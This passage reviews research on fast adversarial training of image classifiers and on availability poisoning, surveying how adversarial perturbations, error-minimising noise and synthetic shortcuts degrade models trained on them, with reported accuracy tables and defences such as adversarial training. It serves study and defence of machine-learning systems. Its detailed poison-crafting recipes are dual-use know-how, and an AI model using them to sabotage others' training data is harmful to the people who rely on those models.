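They also prove that their start speeds up convergence, but the proof assumes that the FGSM step has an ℓ2 length of at most ε, about 0.03 at this budget. A full sign step can move a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about 55 times that limit, so the proof doesn't cover the attack they used.

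### Learned and smoothed starts

A defender can also train a second network to generate the starting points. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a small three-layer generator that takes the clean image and the signs of the loss gradient at that image, and outputs an initial perturbation within the budget. FGSM then starts from the perturbed image. The two networks train together, the generator to raise the loss and the classifier to lower it. The researchers report robustness comparable to that of multi-step training. Because the generator takes a gradient as input, the attack computes two gradients per image, as two-step PGD does.

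Chen and colleagues' backward smoothing chooses a start by its effect on the class scores, much like the output-diversified starts of Tashiro and colleagues. They argue that random starts inside the box give nearly the same scores, so they smooth the loss too little, and that the budget rules out larger noise. (N-FGSM later used larger noise by dropping that constraint.) Their method works in the opposite direction:

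1. Compute the logits of the clean image and add a small random amount to each.
2. Search inside the box for a perturbation that makes the network's output match these altered logits.
3. Take the one-step attack from that perturbation.

Chen and colleagues applied backward smoothing to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 52.74% when trained with a multi-step attack, and 46.98% when trained with a one-step attack from an ordinary random start. They report that backward smoothing gives about the same robustness as the multi-step version in a third of the training time.

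### Do better starts still matter when the loss is regularised?

A regulariser can prevent the collapse even when the attack starts from the clean image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty of one minus the cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse even with a perturbation limit of 32/255, but it was about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

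*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that starts adapted to each image gave better robustness than random ones. It still chose a random start with a regulariser, again because this combination was comparably robust and took less time to train. Its start moves each value up or down by half the budget, as in the even-split version of Tramèr and colleagues' random step.

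A more recent regulariser depends more on the start. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) replace the loss on the adversarial example with an upper bound on it. If Z is the list of logits for the clean image, p its class probabilities, e the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and d the change in the logits caused by the perturbation, the bound is

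L(Z + d) ≤ L(Z) + d · (p − e) + ¼‖d‖₂².

The bound holds because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is at most ½. For example, if the first class is correct and a perturbation changes the logits from (2, 0) to (0, 1), the loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31, which is below the bound of 1.73. The bound's last term penalises any large change in the logits, whether or not it raises the loss. The defender still has to find the perturbation with an attack, so the starting point can affect training.

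You and Lee trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation bound of 8/255 for 100 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the networks trained with this bound throughout.

| Training method | Its usual loss | With the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped random start | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% |
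| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| A few starts shared by all images | 47.75% | 47.76% |
| Starts from all earlier epochs | 48.41% | 48.35% |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% |

The bound narrowed the gap between N-FGSM and the stored starts from 3.2 percentage points to 1.4. It also lowered the clean accuracy of the clipped random start from 84.32% to 71.13%. You and Lee suggest that the random start produces misleading examples and that the bound then smooths the loss around the wrong points.

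An earlier collapse could also explain the result. When Wong and colleagues stopped collapsing runs early, clean accuracy was about 71%, close to the 71.13% here. The table covers only the best checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether the bound made the collapse happen earlier. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the stored-start method has its own regulariser.

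A good start seems to matter more at larger budgets. De Jorge and colleagues tested two regularisers by Sriramanan and colleagues, which by default start with a random step up or down for each value. Both methods collapsed at larger budgets with that start but not with N-FGSM's noise. One of them, guided adversarial training, had not yet collapsed at 10/255, where it reached 43.34% with the default start. N-FGSM alone reached 41.56%, and the two together reached 44.97%.

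## What does a model learn from adversarial examples that keep their original labels?

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on correctly labelled adversarial examples. A poisoner can also supply correctly labelled adversarial examples, within the same perturbation budget of 8/255, but a network trained on them fails on ordinary images. The poisoner computes each example only once, against a network other than the one being trained.

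### The poisoner's objective

An availability poisoner wants the victim model to do badly on clean images. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as one problem nested inside another. The poisoner chooses a perturbation δᵢ for each training image xᵢ to

maximise the average of L(θ(δ), x, y) over clean images,

where θ(δ) stands for the weights that

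minimise the sum of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the training images.

The inner problem describes the victim's training. To get an exact gradient for the outer problem, the poisoner would have to run all of that training, backpropagate through every weight update, and repeat the process after each change to the perturbations. This is infeasible for a deep network, so earlier methods used approximations. One such method trained a separate network to generate the perturbations, which took five to seven days of GPU time even on simple datasets.

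Fowl and colleagues drop the inner problem. They train a crafting model on clean data, freeze its weights θ*, and look for perturbations that

maximise the sum of L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is the ordinary untargeted attack. Each term depends on a single image, so the poisoner can run PGD on the images separately, as they arrive. The objective no longer includes the victim, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the poisons will work.

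In the class-targeted version, the poisoner minimises L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, g(yᵢ)), where g maps each class to a wrong class and no two classes to the same one. Fowl and colleagues define g by numbering the classes and shifting each number by three.

### A dog pushed towards "cat"

Suppose the poisoner takes a photograph of a dog and runs PGD until the crafting model outputs "cat". A person still sees a dog, and the poisoner publishes the picture with the label "dog". Fowl and colleagues propose that the perturbation adds patterns that networks use to recognise cats. A victim trained on many such pictures learns that those patterns go with the label "dog". A clean photograph of a cat contains the same patterns, so the victim calls it a dog. (With the shift by three, dogs in the actual CIFAR-10 experiment went towards "ship", and aeroplanes went towards "cat".)

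A linear example shows how faint patterns can outweigh visible ones. Suppose an image consists of one visible cue and 2,000 faint cues. In a clean dog image, the visible cue is 0.5 and each faint cue is 0.015. In a cat image, every cue has the opposite sign. A linear model adds up the weighted cues and outputs "dog" if the total is positive. If training starts from zero weights, every gradient step keeps the weights proportional to the cue values in a dog image. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the label, so we can set them equal to those values.

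The crafting model then has weights of 0.5 and 0.015, and gives a clean dog a score of 0.5² + 2,000 × 0.015² = 0.70. The poisoner lowers every cue in the dog images by 0.03, from 0.5 to 0.47 and from 0.015 to −0.015, and raises every cue in the cat images by the same amount. The crafting model's score for an altered dog is 0.5 × 0.47 − 2,000 × 0.015² = −0.215, so it outputs "cat".

A victim trained on the altered images has weights of 0.47 and −0.015. It gives an altered dog a score of 0.67, which is correct, but gives a clean dog a score of 0.47 × 0.5 − 2,000 × 0.015² = −0.215. The visible cue still favours "dog", but the faint cues together outweigh it, so the clean dog is an adversarial example for the victim. The two scores of −0.215 are equal because swapping the image and the weights doesn't change the sum.

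Adversarial training avoids this because the attack is recomputed as the weights change. If the weights on the faint cues turned negative, the next attack would raise those cues in the dog images instead of lowering them. The attack can move each faint cue by twice its size, so any weight on a faint cue lowers the worst-case score, and the best weight is zero. Fixed poisons don't change with the weights, so the victim has to fit only one point in each image's box.

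### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean data for 40 epochs and used it to alter all 50,000 training images. The attack used 250 steps of PGD with random data augmentation. They then trained networks with five architectures from random weights on the altered images for 100 epochs and tested them on clean images.

| Training images | ResNet-18 | Range over five architectures |
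|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 92.24% to 94.90% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 40.14% | 33.99% to 52.97% |
| Class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 20.53% to 28.49% |
| Untargeted, 8/255 | 6.25% | 6.11% to 10.98% |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 6.22% to 7.25% |

Random noise with the same 8/255 budget left a ResNet-18 with 90.52% accuracy, so the damage depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size. The poisoned ResNet-18 scored below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes, so it must have learned something about the classes and attached it to the wrong labels.

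On ImageNet, the choice between the two attacks mattered much more. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted poisons lowered this to 45.07% at a budget of 4/255 and 36.63% at 8/255, while class-targeted poisons lowered it to 3.57% and 1.45% at the same budgets.

Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images into a fairly small number of classes. Suppose attacks on images from 1,000 classes pushed them into only 100 of those classes. On average, ten labels would then share each added pattern, and the pattern alone would identify the right label about one time in ten. The victim model would still have to use the visible content to tell those ten classes apart. With class targeting, each pattern accompanies exactly one label. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so fewer labels can share a pattern, but class targeting still helped there at 4/255. Fowl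 and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis separately.

In a face recognition test, the class-targeted attack altered only the photographs of 50 people in a set of more than 10,000. Recognition accuracy for those people was 8%, compared with 86% on clean data.

### Steps, loss and crafting model

The paper's appendix reports results from changing parts of the attack and retraining the victim models. In the figures below, the victim and crafting models are both ResNet-18, and the perturbations are untargeted and at most 8/255.

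| Attack | Victim's accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.35% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% |
| SignAdam, a different optimiser | 6.17% |
| SignAdam, without data augmentation | 6.96% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 48.40% |

More attack steps made the poisons stronger, while the optimiser and the augmentation hardly mattered. The Carlini-Wagner loss produced much weaker poisons than cross-entropy, although it works well for attacking models that are already trained. An attack that ends just past the decision boundary succeeds at test time but may add too little of the wrong class for a new network to learn from. The effect of the Carlini-Wagner loss also varied between victim networks, and its poisons left a GoogLeNet with only 19.25% accuracy.

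The crafting model doesn't need the same architecture as the victim. With other crafting architectures, the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy was between 9.71% and 18.53%. Poisons from an adversarially trained crafting model barely worked, and the victim's accuracy was 81.79%. This fits the proposed explanation, because adversarial training makes a network rely less on the faint patterns that the poisons depend on.

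The appendix has no test that varies only the initial perturbation. However, Fowl and colleagues report that untargeted poisons can be sensitive to it, and that some of their poisoned datasets worked much worse than others. They suspect that the initial perturbation affects which wrong class each image ends up in, but give no figures. The untargeted results in their tables come from one of their better datasets, so a typical run would do worse. They recommend class targeting partly because its results are more stable.

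Restarts are also harder to use in poisoning than in evasion, because a poisoner has to train a new network to learn which dataset does more damage. Fowl and colleagues mention restarts when they discuss computing time, but they don't report how the number of restarts affects the victim.

### Does the victim learn features of the wrong class?

The poisoned networks fit their training data easily. The ResNet-18 victim correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images but only 6.16% of their clean originals. Ordinary overfitting to particular photographs therefore can't explain its failure on the test set. The failure resembles the linear example, where the clean dog was an adversarial example for the victim.

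The victim models' mistakes also depended on which class the attack targeted. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed every image of one class towards a second class, the victims mistook images of the second class for the first. The poisoned data kept its original labels, so information about the crafting model could reach the victim only through the perturbations.

Next, they gave each altered image the label that the crafting model assigned to it, so the dog pushed towards "cat" was now labelled "cat". The ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 78.98%, or to 75.69% when the label was the crafting model's full list of probabilities. A victim can't repair the data this way, because relabelling requires the crafting model, and training one requires clean data that the victim lacks.

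Fowl and colleagues tested whether the new labels could teach the victim the crafting model's decision boundaries regardless of what the images contained. They used the crafting model to label photographs of house numbers and trained a ResNet-18 on those. It reached 30.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the labels carry some information by themselves, but much less than the relabelled CIFAR-10 images provide.

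Another experiment removed all the cat photographs from the relabelled data. The network still learned to recognise clean cats, because the data included aeroplanes altered so that the crafting model classified them as cats. It failed on clean frogs, because the removed cats were the only images pushed towards "frog". It tended to classify frogs as trucks, since the frog photographs in the training data were labelled "truck". The network had therefore learned from the visible frogs as well as from the perturbations.

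### Relabelled datasets and non-robust features

The relabelling test comes from *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. They attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. To show that such features are useful, they trained networks on adversarial examples labelled with the target class. The images looked mislabelled to a person, but the networks classified many clean test images correctly.

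They built one version of the data in which each image had a random target class, and another in which every image of a class had the same target, such as the next class in the list. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain the difference with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. This feature is robust because a perturbation budget of 0.1 is too small to reverse it.

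With random targets, half of the cats and half of the dogs get the label "cat". The attack raises the robust feature to 1.1 in those cats and to −0.9 in those dogs, so the feature averages 0.1 over the images labelled "cat" and −0.1 over those labelled "dog". A network could learn a little from this difference without using any non-robust feature. With fixed targets, all the cats get the label "dog" and have a value of 0.9, while all the dogs get the label "cat" and have a value of −0.9. A network that relied on the robust feature would then be wrong on clean images, so any success on them must come from something else.

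Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage in the random-target data and found that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the leakage occurs and base their argument on the fixed-target data.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raises a different objection. He trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it could still classify clean test images. In his view, training on relabelled adversarial examples is one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a network can learn features from such errors too. If a model labels a horse on green grass as a frog, a new network trained on that label can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. Wallace's result weakens the relabelling experiment as evidence that the perturbations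 contain useful features. It has less bearing on the poisons, whose labels are correct and so contain none of the crafting model's errors.

### From relabelling to poisoning, and Nakkiran's reply

An addendum to *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) turns the fixed-target experiment into a poisoning attack. The experiment numbers the classes from 0 to 9, perturbs each image of class Y towards class Y + 1, and trains a network on the results with the label Y + 1. The network learns to give clean images their true class Y. Subtracting one from every training label restores the original labels. Because the class numbers are arbitrary, a network trained on the restored labels learns the same groupings with every output reduced by one. It therefore classifies clean images of class Y as Y − 1, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. From the results of Ilyas and colleagues,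 Nakkiran calculated that a poisoner with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could make a network output the previous class for 43.7% of clean images.

The main part of the reply tests whether all adversarial examples contain such features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks for the same task and minimised

L(f, x + δ, target class) + the average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, correct class) over the ten networks fᵢ.

The resulting adversarial example has to fool the network f without fooling the other networks. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and ten attack steps.

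| Attack | Fools f | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network outputs Y | Retrained network outputs Y + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks nearly always fooled the original network. With Nakkiran's attack, however, the retrained network almost never recognised the true class Y, and instead learned to label what was visible in the picture as Y + 1. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples are "bugs" specific to one trained network, while standard PGD finds features.

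Engstrom and colleagues agree that both kinds exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They also think the result supports their own view, because the examples that failed to transfer to new networks were also the ones that taught a new network nothing useful.

Under the subtraction argument, these figures imply that if the same images kept their original labels, a network trained on the PGD examples would classify about 40.4% of clean images correctly, and one trained on Nakkiran's examples would classify about 75.9% correctly. An attack that fools the crafting model almost every time can therefore be a weak poison if its examples don't transfer.

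### Do 20-step examples fail as poisons?

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) state in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that adversarial examples made with 20 steps of PGD fail to mislead networks during training, but those made with 250 steps succeed. They take this from two earlier papers and don't report running the comparison themselves.

The negative result comes from *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), in which Huang, Ma and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images with 20 steps of untargeted PGD against a pre-trained ResNet-18, again with a budget of 8/255. They report that a network trained on these images was robust to the noise, but they show its accuracy only as a curve. The positive result comes from Fowl and colleagues, who tested PGD with 50, 100 and 250 steps. Neither paper compared 20 steps with 250 with everything else equal. The experiments also differed in how the researchers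 trained the crafting model and the victim models, and only Fowl and colleagues describe using augmentation during the attack. An unlucky initial perturbation could also have contributed to the difference, given how much untargeted poisons vary.

Results with few attack steps suggest that the victim's accuracy falls gradually as steps increase, rather than dropping at a threshold between 20 and 250 steps. One-step FGSM lowered the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Nakkiran's ten-step examples imply an accuracy of about 40% with original labels, though he used a targeted attack and a different training set-up. With 50 steps, Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy to 16.53%.

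Extra steps may help by making the examples transfer better to other networks. After ten steps, 99.6% of images fooled Nakkiran's original network, but only 52.1% fooled a new one. More steps could barely raise the success rate on the original network, which is the usual measure of an evasion attack, but they could still raise it on networks the attacker had never seen. A direct test would hold the crafting model, augmentation and initial perturbation fixed, vary only the number of steps, and measure both transfer and the victim's accuracy.

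### Noise that lowers the loss

Since raising the loss had failed in their experiment, Huang and colleagues tried lowering it. Their error-minimising noise solves

minimise, over θ and δ, the average of L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Each attack step subtracts the sign of the gradient for the correct class, as in the hypocritical examples of Tao and colleagues, but the network is still in training. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

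1. Start with an untrained network and update its weights ten times on the perturbed images.
2. Take 20 steps on each image's perturbation to lower the network's loss, staying within the budget.
3. Repeat both stages until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.

A new ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images, and three other architectures reached between 18.89% and 29.00%. When Huang and colleagues used one perturbation for all the images in a class, the ResNet-18 reached 16.42%.

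They attribute the effect to the low loss. The gradient is small when the loss is near zero, so the images have little influence on the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because a newly initialised victim model doesn't start with a low loss on these images. It must first learn something that lets it predict the labels, and whatever it learns doesn't work on clean images.

The two methods also have different aims. According to Liu and colleagues, some researchers judge an availability poison by how far accuracy falls, while others want accuracy to end up near random guessing. Under the second, stricter reading of "unlearnable", an accuracy of 6% can be worse for the poisoner than 10%, because the victim's model may have learned to separate the classes but swapped their names. The victim could then use a small set of clean labelled images to find out which names to swap back.

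### Poisons as shortcuts

Perturbations that raise the loss and perturbations that lower it both ruin the training data, which suggests that they have something in common. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for it in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* by training simple models on CIFAR-10 perturbations alone, each with the label of its image. The table shows how many of those training examples each model could fit.

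| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Untargeted adversarial perturbations | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Class-targeted adversarial perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A weighted sum of pixel values can recover the label from almost any of these perturbations, but from only half of the clean photographs. Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbations act as shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data and are easier to learn than the objects themselves. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them is also using a shortcut. The shortcut in a poisoned image is too faint to see, and test images don't contain it.

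To check whether a shortcut is enough, they made perturbations without using any images or a model to craft them. They picked a random corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class and drew points around it. They then enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8-pixel patch, scaled the result down and added it to the images of that class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 13.54% test accuracy. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, compared with about 4,100 seconds for adversarial poisons on the same machine.

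Linear separability isn't sufficient for a successful attack, although Yu and colleagues say it is. In one of their experiments, they drew a separate value for each pixel instead of using patches. The perturbations were still easy to separate, but accuracy on clean images stayed high. The victim models were trained with random crops and flips, which move pixels around. A shortcut has to remain learnable after such changes, and it probably also has to be a pattern that the local filters in an image network can detect.

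The shortcut account also doesn't explain everything Fowl and colleagues observed. If the victim learns an arbitrary pattern that is absent at test time, its accuracy should fall to chance, and synthetic noise did bring it close to 10%. But the account doesn't explain why accuracy would fall below 10% or why the victim would confuse particular pairs of classes. Those results make sense if adversarial perturbations are easy to learn and also resemble real features of another class. Clean test images of that class then contain features that the victim learned to associate with the wrong label.

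### Poisons from a linear classifier

If simple patterns are enough, a deep crafting model may be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues replace it with a linear classifier. They train it on clean images, start each δ from uniform random noise, and take 30 sign steps to minimise

The loss is 0.9 × (cross-entropy loss on δ alone, with the correct label) + 0.1 × (distance between the prediction for x − δ and equal probabilities for all classes).

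The poisoner publishes x − δ. The larger term makes δ look like the correct class to the linear classifier, so subtracting δ removes evidence for that class from the image. This is close to an untargeted attack on a linear crafting model, like the one in the example with 2,000 faint cues. The method therefore has much in common with adversarial poisoning, although Liu and colleagues designed it to create a shortcut.

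On CIFAR-10, it left a ResNet-18 with 12.77% accuracy and four other architectures with 14.05% to 20.32%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all five networks were below 4%. Making the CIFAR-10 perturbations took about 40 seconds. Liu and colleagues measured 40,140 seconds for adversarial poisoning, roughly ten times what Yu and colleagues measured, so the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the set-up.

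Liu and colleagues also reran the earlier methods, using the original code and training every ResNet-18 victim with crops and flips.

| Poisoning method | Original paper | Rerun in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial poisoning | 7.25% | 19.11% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.93% | 24.82% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54% | 23.92% |
| Linear classifier | 12.77% | 12.87% |

All three older methods still did severe damage, but less than their own papers had reported. The synthetic patches may have done less damage partly because their budget was smaller. Liu and colleagues report an ℓ2 length of 1, while the original settings work out to about 1.3. In the rerun of adversarial poisoning, accuracy stayed above the 10% expected by chance, so pushing it below chance seems to depend on how the examples are crafted and how the model is trained.

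Liu and colleagues also moved perturbations from one image to another and checked whether the victim's prediction followed the perturbation. With their own method, it did on 96.4% of test images. They list error-minimising noise and the synthetic patches among the other methods with high scores, but not adversarial poisoning. The perturbations from adversarial poisoning may depend more on the image they were made for, and so act less like a simple tag for the label.

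Liu and colleagues also argue that poisons work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measure this by how much accuracy a network loses under FGSM. When they trained a network on 10% clean and 90% poisoned images, FGSM with a budget of 1/255 lowered its accuracy from 74.8% to 19.6%. For a network trained on clean images alone, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 48.6%. All eight poisoning methods they tested made networks more vulnerable to FGSM.

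This is weak evidence of linearity. A network that relies on patterns no larger than 8/255 would be easy to fool even if it were far from linear, because small perturbations could erase or reverse those patterns. Comparing gradients at nearby points, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did to study catastrophic overfitting, would measure linearity more directly.

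## Can a model still be trained well on data poisoned in this way?

Fowl and colleagues poisoned every training image in their main CIFAR-10 experiment. They also tested mixtures of clean and poisoned images, and compared each mixture with training on its clean images alone. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for training perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Clean share of the training set | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, with the poisoned images | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, with the poisoned images |
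|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

When half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, training on the full set gave accuracy 0.3 percentage points lower than training on the clean half alone. A fully clean training set gave 94.56%, about two points higher than the clean half. Fowl and colleagues count a poison as effective if adding it to the clean images doesn't significantly improve accuracy. By that standard, the poisons were not effective when only 10% of the data was clean, because adding them raised accuracy by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. A network can apparently learn something useful from poisoned images once it also has some clean ones.

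### Protecting only one's own photographs

A person who alters their own photographs before posting them can't alter anybody else's. The company that collects the photographs will still have plenty of clean images, so its model will stay accurate overall. The person only needs the model to fail to recognize their face.

The face recognition test by Fowl and colleagues is closer to this situation. They altered only 50 people's photographs, and accuracy on those people was 8%, compared with 16% using the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues. Clean photographs of other people did not undo the protection, because they contained little information about what the 50 looked like.

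Clean photographs of the same person could undo the protection. Somebody who starts altering photographs today may already have unaltered ones online, and friends may post more. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean, or about 500 of the 5,000 in each class, that was enough for 85% accuracy. A few clean portraits would teach a model less than 500 images would, and Fowl and colleagues didn't test a mix of clean and altered photographs of one person. Their 8% figure therefore applies to people who have altered every photograph the trainer collects.

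### Why adversarial training helps

If a poisoner raises a pixel from 120 to 128, an attack with a budget of eight levels can lower it to 120 again. The same is true of every pixel, so the clean image lies inside the eight-level ball around its poisoned version. Adversarial training on the poisoned images trains the network to classify everything in that ball correctly, including the clean image.

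Tao, Feng and colleagues turned this observation into a bound in *Provable Defense Against Delusive Poisoning* (2021). Let x be a clean image, x′ = x + δ its poisoned version with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and y the unchanged label. Since x = x′ − δ, any weights θ satisfy

L(θ, x, y) ≤ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′ + η, y).

Averaging both sides over all the images that could occur gives

average loss on clean data ≤ average worst-case loss on poisoned data.

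Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the clean loss. This bound requires the trainer's budget to be at least as large as the poisoner's. With a budget of four levels, for example, the trainer's attack could lower the pixel only to 124.

The upper bound can also be too high to be useful. If a network withstands the worst perturbation on only half of the poisoned images, the corresponding bound on errors allows it to misclassify half of the clean ones. The trainer minimises the loss on a limited number of images and uses PGD to approximate the maximum, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on new images.

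A trainer's budget smaller than the poisoner's can still work in practice. In the earlier example with 2,000 faint cues, the poisoner lowered each cue in the dog images from 0.015 to −0.015. A trainer whose attack can move each cue by more than 0.015, half the poisoner's budget, can reverse its sign again, so the cue no longer helps the network predict the label. However, a budget just above that threshold leaves the clean image outside the trainer's ball, so the bound no longer applies.

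### The defences tested in 2021

Fowl and colleagues tried seven defences on a ResNet-18 trained on class-targeted poisons. Without a defence, such a network reached 7.25%.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |
| Differentially private training | 24.61% |
| Mixup | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94% |
| CutMix | 10.09% |
| Cutout | 8.11% |
| Random noise | 6.55% |

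Differentially private training limits the size of the gradients and adds noise to them, so small changes in the data affect the model less. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and Cutout removes a patch.

Only adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy, and the resulting network was still 11.5 percentage points less accurate than one trained normally on clean data. Adversarial training itself causes most of this loss. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training reached 85.10% accuracy with clean training data and 82.70% with adversarial poisons, so the poison lowered accuracy by a further 2.4 points.

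The defence lowers accuracy more on larger datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91% when its developers used adversarial training on clean images. Adversarial training also requires extra gradient computations.

A very shallow network can also avoid the poison, but it is a poor classifier even on clean data. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a three-layer network without convolutions reached 61.03% accuracy on adversarial poisons and 62.12% on clean data.

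### What each side can do

Later studies differ in what they let the poisoner and the trainer do, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. In the main tests by Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner alters every image without knowing which architecture or training settings the trainer will use, and the trainer starts from random weights. Other researchers let the trainer add clean data, start from a pretrained network, or process the images before training.

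The defences also need different resources. For adversarial training, the trainer has to guess what size of perturbation to train against. Some methods for removing perturbations need a separate generative model trained on other images. To choose between defences, the trainer needs clean labelled test images. Test images from the same poisoned collection would probably give misleadingly high scores, because they contain the patterns that the network has learned to use.

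Whether the poisoning succeeds also depends on the poisoner's aim. A company that publishes a whole dataset may want every model trained on it to fail, but a person who poisons a few photographs succeeds if the trainer discards them, even though the model's overall accuracy doesn't change.

### Poisons built to survive adversarial training

In 2022, Fu, He and colleagues introduced robust error-minimising noise, a poison designed to withstand adversarial training. The poisoner simulates a victim model being trained adversarially. An inner attack alters each poisoned image to raise the loss, and the poisoner adjusts the poison to lower the resulting loss. The network then has an easy pattern to learn even while under attack. In 2024, stable error-minimising noise replaced the inner attack with random perturbations.

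In 2023, Wen and colleagues introduced another method, ENTF, which pushes each image's features away from the centre of its class. It targets adversarial training and has little effect on a network trained normally.

In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a poison meant to work in both cases. They start from the mutual information between a network's features for a clean image, Z, and its features for the poisoned version, Z′. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They argue that if Z′ reveals little about Z, a network trained on poisoned images will do badly on clean ones.

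Mutual information is hard to optimise directly. Zhu and colleagues instead prove an upper bound that contains the term

½ × the average over classes of ln det Σ_y,

where Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the poisoned features in class y. Its determinant is small when those features lie close together in at least one direction. Their perturbations therefore make images of the same class produce similar features, while keeping different classes apart. They update the perturbations and a crafting network in turn, for 100 passes through the data.

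The proof assumes that the features in each class are nearly Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues also treat another term in the bound as constant, but it depends on the relation between clean and poisoned features, and changing the perturbations can change it. A lower covariance therefore doesn't guarantee lower mutual information.

Their experiments partly support the idea. When they added a penalty on estimated mutual information to error-minimising noise, the victim's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. But the measure doesn't rank every poison correctly. Autoregressive noise, which a formula generates without a crafting model, reduced mutual information more than adversarial poisoning did, yet the victim's accuracy was higher (17.41% compared with 11.21%).

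The next table gives their results for adversarial training at several budgets. All the poisons have a budget of 8/255, and the victim is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights.

| Training data | Normal training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Adversarial poisons | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
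| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
| Stable error-minimising noise | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| ENTF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| Mutual-information method | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Against adversarial poisons, training with half the poisoner's budget worked better than training with the full budget, because it removed most of the harm and lowered clean accuracy less. The robust and stable versions of error-minimising noise were still effective poisons when the trainer's budget was 4/255, but not when it was 6/255. Zhu and colleagues say that such poisons work only when the trainer's budget is less than half of the poisoner's, but they also report strong effects at exactly half.

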